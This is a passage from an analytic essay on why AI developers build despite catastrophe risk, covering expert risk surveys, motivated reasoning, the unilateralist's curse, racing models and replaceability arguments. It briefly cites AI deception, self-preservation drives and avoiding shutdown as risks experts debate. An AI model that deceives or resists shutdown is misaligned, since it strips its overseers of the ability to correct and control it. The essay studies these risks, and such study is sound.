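A more recent study gave higher probabilities for a much milder event. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and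 weapons design. With cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12%.

However, a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina exceeded), or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A developer could accept every figure in the study and still put the chance of extinction at 1%. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

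A single event can belong to several of the 18 categories, so the figures do not add up to near-certain disaster. A pandemic engineered with AI, for instance, would count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and they warn readers against inferring it. The experts rated the severity only of risks in their own fields, and specialists in a danger may take it more seriously than others do.

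### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, tested whether people disagree so much because they have never properly listened to each other. They used an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who hold opposing views. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the concerned participants were all specialists in the subject. Both groups estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

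The participants read, debated and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. From start to end, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers were paying more attention to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

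The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could operate autonomously, including by avoiding attempts to shut it down. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would, on average, narrow this by only about 5%, to about 21.5 points. Most of the gap will therefore probably remain in 2030, even if one side turns out to be much better at predicting what AI can do by then.

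The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was about how soon things could go wrong and whether the result would be an irreversible collapse. Informed people can therefore argue for weeks and still give estimates of the nearer-term risk that are more than a hundredfold apart. The project recruited people because they disagreed, so its results can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

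A developer who estimates the risk at 2% is below the median AI researcher and about 17 times above the median sceptic. Nobody knows which group is right, so a critic who calls the estimate too low would have to find a fault in how the developer arrived at it, such as test results it ignored. But the range of expert opinion makes extreme confidence hard to defend. A developer who put the risk at one in a million would need to explain why even the sceptics' estimates were over a thousand times higher. Many sceptics found their own low forecasts worrying. Some developers don't estimate the risk lower than AI researchers do, since some of the chief executives' estimates that Noetel reports are well above the researchers' median.

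### Different evidence and different models

A developer may have a lower estimate than other people because it knows things they don't. It can test unreleased systems and see how well its safety measures work. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, which could also raise the developer's estimate. People with the same evidence can still disagree if they have different ideas about how a catastrophe would happen.

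Rosenberg and colleagues' participants differed over how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 60%, 70% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall risk of 19%. Someone who gives them 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% gets 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how moderate disagreements multiply. The two people differ by at most a factor of seven on any step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 189. The calculation underestimates the risk if a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps.

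These differences came from broader ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar divide among 111 AI experts, mostly academics. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Another group saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

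Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other experts. But the connection between knowledge and concern was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave respondents short passages to read, including some that argued AI was dangerous, their views hardly changed.

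Field's survey measured agreement on a five-point scale, so it doesn't show what probability anyone would give. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded. AI Impacts reports that in Grace and colleagues' much larger survey, researchers who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate as everyone else. Ignorance of safety research may explain some low estimates, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of them.

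*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. It separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Two people who would accept the same level of risk can still estimate different probabilities because they differ on any of the first three. If they differ only in how they define doom, though, their estimates are for different outcomes and don't reflect a real difference in belief.

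### Motivated reasoning

A developer's estimate may also be low because the developer wants the risk to be low. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants, and it need not involve lying. Someone with a large stake in an AI company might examine every alarming argument until they find a flaw but accept a reassuring one on first reading. Each judgement can seem sensible to them even though the overall estimate is too low.

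O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. Staff at frontier developers have such a stake, but there is little direct evidence of how much it affects their estimates. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that others overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 versus 3.27 on the five-point scale), but fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry. AI Impacts reports that both industry and academic researchers in the larger survey gave median estimates of at least 5%. Most people in industry don't run frontier developers, so neither survey can rule out a strong effect among those who do.

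Comparing people's estimates before and after they leave a company would not settle the matter either. Their estimates might rise because they no longer have shares or colleagues to defend, but people who become more worried for other reasons are also more likely to resign. Incentives can also raise estimates, because researchers who study AI catastrophe may get more funding and attention if people think it is likely.

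Motivated reasoning makes a belief gap harder to interpret. Suppose a developer's threshold for acceptable risk is 10%. It would estimate the risk at 15% if it had nothing to gain, but its wish to build lowers the estimate to 5%. This is still a belief gap, because the developer's unusually low estimate, not its threshold, sets it apart from other people. But since the wish to build lowered the estimate, new evidence of danger may only lead the developer to look harder for reasons to dismiss it.

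### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can be too optimistic on average even if nobody is biased and everyone wants what is best for humanity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action still goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value enough, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

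One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose that the available evidence, properly weighed, supports a risk of 20%, and that every potential developer has a threshold of 10%. None of them should build. But their estimates vary, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly arriving at a figure below 10%. If p is that chance and N is the number of developers, the probability that at least one builds is

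1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one developer builds is 10% with one developer, 41% with five (1 − 0.9^5), and 65% with ten (1 − 0.9^10). Even if the group's average estimate is exactly right, that doesn't determine whether anyone builds. A survey of only the companies that built would find that all of them had estimates below 10%.

This calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read much of the same research and hire people from one another, so the same bad argument may persuade several of them. If they always made their mistakes together, the chance that at least one would build would stay at 10% however many developers there were, but whenever one built, all the others would build at the same time.

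Real developers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a misleading argument has a 50% chance of becoming popular. If it does, each developer has an 18% chance of underestimating the risk this badly, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. The average is still 10%, but the probability that at least one builds is 36% with five developers and 52% with ten. Correlation makes it less likely that anyone builds but more likely that many do. With ten developers, the average number who build is one in all these cases. A bias they all share, however, can raise each developer's chance of error and so make building more likely overall.

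Developers could allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. A careful bidder therefore asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else values it less, and bids below their first estimate. Similarly, a developer could ask how likely a catastrophe is if every other potential developer thinks building is too dangerous. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate that the action's value is above zero. If four people could each act, each should do so only if their estimate is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error.

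A developer should take little comfort from seeing several other companies build AI too, because people who thought it was too dangerous may never have started a company, and some who changed their minds have left. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar problem with letting only those able to act vote on whether to act. Such a vote would leave out anyone who decided against it early and never acquired the means.

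### Builders with high thresholds

The same process can select people for their values. Suppose everybody correctly estimates the risk at 20%, but one potential developer in ten will accept a risk of up to 30% and the rest will accept at most 10%. The probability that at least one builds is again 41% with five developers and 65% with ten, but here the builders differ from the others only in how much risk they will accept.

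If people differ both in their estimates of the risk and in the most risk they would accept (their threshold), some developers will build because their estimates are low and others because their thresholds are high. Suppose one person in ten estimates the risk at 5% and the rest at 20%, and that, independently, one in ten has a threshold of 30% and the rest 10%. Anyone with the low estimate or the high threshold will build, which is 19% of people. About 53% of these builders have the low estimate, compared with 10% of the whole group. The other 47% share the majority's estimate and build only because of their high threshold.

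Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has remarked that senior staff are more concerned than junior staff. If the simplest explanations for low estimates were right, senior staff would be less concerned. They usually have more money and status at stake, so motivated reasoning should affect them more. They also tend to see more of the company's internal evidence, which should make them less worried if that evidence is reassuring. And if a company's founders started it because they were unusually optimistic, they should be among the least concerned.

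Other reports from September 2026 also suggest that some of the people building AI are concerned about it. Nolan reported that important Anthropic staff publicly endorsed Coxon's warning while continuing to work there. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that, only days earlier, OpenAI's leaders had described AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase.

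But Marks's remark compares colleagues, whereas selection of optimists mainly separates people who build AI from people who refuse to. If junior staff put the risk at 5%, senior staff at 15% and those who refused to join at 30%, Marks would be right and everyone at the company would still be more optimistic than the people who stayed away. Someone may also worry more because they have thought harder about how bad a catastrophe would be, without thinking it more likely. The remark is also only one employee's impression. If it is accurate, though, low risk estimates are a poor explanation for why the most senior people build AI, and a high threshold for acceptable risk or the belief that rivals would build it anyway becomes more plausible.

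## Why rivals can make a cautious developer build

The threshold rule assigns a value of zero to not building, as if nobody else could build the system. But frontier developers have rivals, and a developer that thinks building is dangerous may think that letting a rival build the system is worse.

### Total risk and added risk

Total risk is the probability of catastrophe if a developer builds. Added risk is total risk minus the probability of catastrophe if the developer doesn't build, which depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose building carries a total risk of 20%. If nobody else would build, the added risk is also 20%. If a rival would certainly build an equally dangerous system instead, the added risk is zero, although everyone still faces a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the rival's system would carry a 30% risk, the added risk is minus 10 percentage points, because the developer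 makes a catastrophe less likely by building first.

A company can therefore say without contradiction that humanity is taking far too much risk and that its own work adds little or nothing to that risk. Whether the second claim is true depends on the company's rivals.

### The threshold rule with a rival

Suppose that if the developer abstains, a rival builds with probability r. The rival's system causes a catastrophe with probability q, and the developer values the rival's success at b. A catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. Abstaining is then worth r[(1 − q)b − qL], and the developer builds when

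(1 − p)B − pL > r[(1 − q)b − qL]

If r is zero, so is the right-hand side, and this becomes the original rule.

Consider a developer with the same beliefs and values as the cautious comparison group in the first section. It estimates its own risk at 20% and has B = 1 and L = 9, so its threshold is 10% and building is worth −1.0.

| Situation | r | q | b | Value of abstaining | Added risk | Decision |
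|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0% | – | – | 0 | +20 points | Abstain |
| More dangerous rival | 90% | 30% | 1 | −1.8 | −7 points | Build |
| Equally dangerous rival | 90% | 20% | 1 | −0.9 | +2 points | Abstain |
| Equally dangerous rival, and the developer cares who wins | 90% | 20% | 0 | −1.62 | +2 points | Build |

Believing that a rival is more dangerous can lead a cautious developer to build. Abstaining would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe (90% of 30%), compared with 20% if it builds, so it builds even though it expects a bad result either way. It doesn't need to think the rival is reckless. With r at 90%, it builds if it puts the rival's risk above about 21%, barely a point higher than its own.

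When the rival is equally dangerous and the developer doesn't mind who succeeds, the developer abstains, because that leaves a 10% chance that nobody will build. If it places no value on the rival's success, it builds, this time because it cares who wins. A mild preference is enough, since it builds for any b below about 0.86.

If the developer could be sure that the rival would abstain too, it would be in the same position as with no rival, and would abstain whatever it thought of the rival. It doesn't need complete certainty. The developer with the more dangerous rival abstains once r falls below 50%, and the one that cares who wins abstains once r falls below about 56%. Assurance would not stop a developer that estimates the risk at 2%, or one with a threshold of 30%, since both would build even without rivals.

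If the developer values both successes equally, so that b = B, the rule can be rearranged as

p − rq < (1 − r) × B/(B + L)

The left-hand side is the added risk. The right-hand side is the original threshold multiplied by the chance that nobody would build if the developer abstained. Here that is 10% of 10%, so the developer should accept at most one percentage point of added risk. The limit is low because a rival who would build anyway would also deliver most of the benefits. A company that excludes the risk its rivals would have caused must also exclude the benefits they would have delivered, such as cures.

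### When both build

The rule assumes that only one party builds, so the developer keeps the rival out by going first. In practice, AI companies build alongside each other. Suppose the more dangerous rival has a 90% chance of building, regardless of what the developer does. If both build, and the developer's 20% risk and the rival's 30% risk are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Joining is then worth about −3.2, compared with −1.8 for abstaining, so the developer should stay out.

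The two systems might share flaws, so that the safer one fails only when the more dangerous one does. The total risk if both build would then be 30%, and joining would be worth −1.9, still slightly worse than abstaining. A developer that is safer than its rival therefore reduces the danger only if it displaces the rival or makes the rival safer. If the risks are independent, joining would have to cut the rival's risk from 30% to about 11% to be worthwhile.

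A developer who wants to win can still have a reason to join the race. If both systems carry the same 20% risk, fail in the same situations and are equally likely to win, a developer who places no value on the rival's success gets −1.36 from joining and −1.62 from abstaining.

### Racing by cutting safety

Developers also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a utility of 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster, and 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

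Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins now end in disaster slightly more often, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or full precautions if that comes to 1 or more. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how bad each team thinks it would be for a rival to win), and μ is how much capability matters, relative to cutting safety, in winning the race. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance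 of disaster is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

In this race, each of the two hostile teams has an expected payoff of 0.25, according to the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each would get 0.5 if both took full precautions, but neither will do so alone, because the other could then win more often by taking fewer.

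Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being careful. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it may not if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

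Less hostility would lower all these figures. On the scale of the threshold rule, enmity is (B − b)/(B + L), so a developer with B = 1, L = 9 and b = 0 has an enmity of 0.1. With μ still at 1, two such teams would take full precautions if neither knew its own or its rival's capability. The chance of disaster would be about 10% if both teams knew both capabilities, but about 39% if each knew only its own. A team with an enmity of 1 would regard a rival's success as being as bad as human extinction. The model is therefore more worrying for a race between hostile states than for one between companies that want the profits, unless cutting corners matters far more than skill. The model also doesn't include the option of staying out of the race.

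Some evidence suggests that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The game put no lives at risk, so people might be more careful in a real race.

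### Whether a worse catastrophe would stop the race

It seems natural to expect that rivals would stop racing if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. In the model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

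Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But the leader expects a net gain only if πV is greater than I plus its expected loss from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

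Suppose π is 80%, I is 0.4 and D is 9. A player deploys if the prize exceeds 0.5 but expects a net loss unless it exceeds 2.75. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 5 and leaves the first at 0.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region.

If a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the loss no longer cancels and becomes a reason to go first. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the rival's probability is 70%, the premium is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9. This is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Because the premium grows with D, on these assumptions the people who worry most about catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race.

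The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy and its system is equally dangerous (r = 1 and q = p in the extended threshold rule). The developer then builds whenever it prefers its own success to the rival's. If r is 90% instead, abstaining has a 10% chance of preventing deployment altogether, so a large enough L can still make the developer abstain. With b = 0 and both risks at 20%, the developer builds only if the catastrophe is less than 40 times as bad as success is good. A developer with a threshold of 1% thinks it is 99 times as bad, and would abstain.

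Tan argues that the race has already started, so each player should expect the other to keep accelerating. But rivals may respond to each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technological advances raise their own profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. As the technology advances, the risk eventually outweighs the extra profit, and each firm then prefers to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

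If news travels slowly enough, two rival firms may race until disaster strikes. They always do so if each thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. Faster news does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. They compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one in which the leader waits for safety to catch up. If the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk both patterns are stable, and at high risk only waiting is. Fudenberg and Koh vary the probability of disaster and Tan varies the size of the loss, but raising either increases the expected loss. Their result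 is therefore a good reason to think that danger can deter a race. Whether it does depends heavily on whether firms can observe each other and react in time.

### "Someone else will do it"

A developer who justifies building by pointing to rivals assumes that someone else would build if it didn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most research programmes have far fewer resources than a frontier developer, so the number of rivals that could take its place is much smaller.

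Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and previously ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that too many companies don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic left the race they would be delighted and find recruiting easier. He pointed out that he is married to Anthropic's president and isn't neutral. A year later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees don't decide what their companies do, but the petition is evidence that at least some people at rival companies would prefer to slow down if others did.

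The claim can also be true of each company yet describe the group poorly. If three companies each build only because the other two would, each is right about its rivals, but all three would stop if they could rely on one another to stop too. Karnofsky answers that the others would race regardless, in which case r stays high whatever a cautious company does.

Abstaining can still be worthwhile if a rival would build the same system two years later, because those two years could go into safety research. A single probability that a rival would build "anyway" doesn't account for this delay.

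Many developers also assume that the rival would be less safe. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' work in roughly this way, and at most one of them can be running the safest company. In the example above, a difference of just over one percentage point was enough to change the decision. Nobody can measure such a small difference directly, since informed people's estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Comparing two developers can still be easier than estimating the risk from either, just as a passenger may know which of two drivers is more careful without knowing how likely either is to crash. But companies are judging themselves here, and motivated reasoning can distort that judgement as easily as their estimates of the total risk.

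### Whether joining speeds up the race

Even a safer company could do harm by pushing others to move faster. Karnofsky concedes that AI progress would slow if everyone who shares his concerns avoided AI companies, but he expects the slowdown to be slight. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, counts faster progress and a more intense race among the main downsides of Anthropic's existence. He thinks the benefits are probably larger, because a safety-minded frontier company can do things that others can't or won't, such as testing industry practices and sharing credible evidence of danger, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

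Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Companies that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but moving faster leaves less time for safety research.

| Companies racing | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
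|---|---|---|
| Two | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 15 months | 81% |

In this version, an extra company adds no danger if nobody speeds up. The risk rises only because each company races harder when it has more rivals. On these figures, a third company that joined two others would have to make the industry much safer in other ways to offset the added risk.

Gan also considers what happens if one of three companies almost stops its capability research. The other two respond by cutting the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common limit for all three would reduce it much further, to 6%, but the fall to 57% is large for one company to achieve alone.

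These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and adjusted the model so that three companies would race at the assumed speed. The model also omits the effect Karnofsky stresses, that investors and staff might move to the remaining rivals. Still, it shows a weakness in the case for building to keep out a more dangerous rival, because the rival's risk may depend on whether the developer joins. If the rival would run a 30% risk in a race but only a 20% risk without one, a developer whose own risk is 20% should compare it with the lower figure and abstain.

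### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

The best-known discussion of this argument is a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In Glover's example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could say the same. Even so, he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find the argument hard to refute.

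Glover's main reply is that the scientist has overlooked some of the consequences. The scientist could have done useful research instead. Refusing on principle might also influence colleagues, which being turned down for the job would not. Small effects can build on each other in what he calls spirals, as when each person who sells a currency makes others more eager to sell. Similarly, each respected researcher who joins an AI company may make the race seem more acceptable and harder to stop. But Glover admits that such effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do less harm by taking the job.

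Glover also objects to ignoring harms because they are small. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company that shortens the time for safety research by a few days can't treat its contribution as zero just because nobody would notice the loss of those days alone.

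Some people think that certain acts are wrong even if refusing makes things worse. Glover discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots one. Williams thinks it isn't obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover replies that refusing for the sake of one's integrity puts that integrity above 19 lives. A developer faces a similar choice when the only alternative to building is to let a more dangerous rival build. In the example above, refusing raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 27%. But unlike the visitor, who knows what the soldiers will do, the developer is relying on its own estimates of r and q, which may be wrong in its favour.

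Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome if that person would have been harder to replace. This is a problem for a company that claims both that others would build anyway and that it is unusually good at safety. If it really is unusually good at safety, it is not replaceable, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its choice makes no difference and has to show that its choice makes the outcome better.

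### Belief, value or neither

We can classify a rival motive by asking what the comparison group would do in the developer's position. If its members share the developer's values and its beliefs about the rival, they would build too. In that case there is no belief gap or value gap, and the developer builds because it faces a choice that the group doesn't.

If the group thinks the rival would stop, or would be just as safe, it disagrees with the developer about how much risk the developer adds by building. This is a difference in belief, but it may not be a belief gap in the usual sense, because both may give the same estimate of the total risk. A survey that measures only p(doom) would miss it.

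If the group agrees with a developer about the rival but cares less about who wins, the two have a value gap. Facing an equally dangerous rival with a 90% chance of building, the group would build only if its own risk were below 19%. A developer that places no value on the rival's success would build at any risk up to 26%. The comparison has to assume the same rival for both, because a more dangerous rival would raise the group's limit to 28% without any change in its values.

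A company's reason for wanting to win also matters. One that wants the profits or fame for itself keeps the gains while exposing everyone to the added risk. Another may fear that a hostile government would use AI to oppress people. That company and the group differ in values if the group agrees this would happen but thinks it less bad, and in beliefs if the group doubts it would happen.

These motives can strengthen each other. In Gan's model, companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each ignores the losses its speed imposes on the others. With both motives present, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 12% without the prize for speed, and to 33% if the prize remains but each company counts the full harm from its own research. A company that counts only a third of the harm it causes responds three times as strongly to any private reason to hurry, including the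 prize. The model counts only losses to the companies themselves, so it leaves out the far larger loss that would fall on everyone else.

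## Why the decision to build does not reveal its reason

A developer with a belief gap builds, and so does one with a value gap or one that fears a rival. Even without rivals, an observer learns little from seeing a developer build. Under the threshold rule, building beats not building when pL is less than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

pL/((1 − p)B) < 1

The left-hand side is the expected loss divided by the expected benefit. The decision to build shows that this ratio is below 1, but not whether that is because p is small or because L is small compared with B.

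Suppose an optimistic developer estimates the risk at 2% and thinks the loss is nine times as large as the benefit. A risk-tolerant developer estimates the risk at 20% and thinks the loss is only about 0.73 times as large as the benefit. Their ratios are equal:

0.02 × 9/0.98 = 0.2 × 0.73/0.8 = 0.18

The optimistic developer and the risk-tolerant developer both build, and they would still agree if the stakes changed. Each would stop if the loss grew to more than about 5.4 times its current size. Each would give up as much as 9% of the benefit of success for a network of shelters that could halve the loss. Yet the optimistic developer's threshold is 10%, and the risk-tolerant developer's is 58%.

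Cost-shifting alone can produce the figure of 0.73, though it may seem strange to value success more than the loss of everyone alive. A developer would arrive at 0.73 if it agreed that the full loss is nine times the benefit but counted only a twelfth of that loss.

Many other pairs of numbers give the same ratio. A developer who estimates the risk at 0.1% and thinks the loss is 183 times the benefit would make these choices too, and so would one who estimates the risk at 50% and thinks the loss is 0.18 times the benefit. Manski (2004) points out more generally in *Measuring Expectations* that many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same observed choices. Economists usually deal with this by making assumptions about what people expect.

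### How Savage got a single probability from choices

The usual way to infer beliefs from behaviour is to offer bets. Someone who has no preference between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of paying $100 seems to think the chance of rain is 30%.

The American statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theory in 1954. It starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act has some consequence in each possible state of the world. Savage proved that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if they assigned each event a single probability and maximized expected utility.

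The probability is unique only because Savage assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state. If $100 were worth less to someone on rainy days, they would bet on rain less eagerly than their belief alone would justify. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows the difficulty in one line. If p is the probability of a state, u is the utility of a consequence, and q is any other probability above zero, then

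p × u = q × (p/q)u

Replacing p with q therefore changes none of the person's choices, as long as the utility of everything in that state is multiplied by p/q. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. Savage's method gives the event a probability of one half. But the person would choose the same way if they thought the event had a one-in-three chance and valued the prize twice as much when it happened. The two developers differ in the same way, since the risk-tolerant one thinks the odds of catastrophe are about 12 times as high as the other does and gives the loss about a twelfth of the weight.

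Savage's axioms rule out some cases where values depend on the state, but this example satisfies all of them. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, therefore calls the assumption of equal value a "convention". *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices can show whether a person behaves as if consequences had the same value in every state, but only other kinds of data can show whether the values really are the same.

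### When the state is death or extinction

The convention is reasonable for a bet on a football match between two teams the person doesn't care about, but much less so when one of the states would transform or end the person's life. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1987) raised this problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) develops Aumann's example, in which Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is an expert on the procedure, and someone tries to find out what he thinks her chances are by letting him bet on the result.

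Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If he would enjoy money only half as much after her death, he will bet as if her chance of survival were two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will pay nothing for a bet that pays out only if she dies, so an observer using Savage's method will conclude that he considers her death impossible. Neither pattern violates Savage's axioms, so the observer cannot tell from the bets that the inferred probability is wrong.

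Other reactions to bereavement would be easier to detect. If it made Mr Smith more cautious with money, his bets could contradict one another. In Baccelli's example, when the prize is $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if his wife lives than bet on her death. When the prize is $9, he prefers the bet on her death. The observer can then see that his bets conflict, but still can't recover his belief about her survival.

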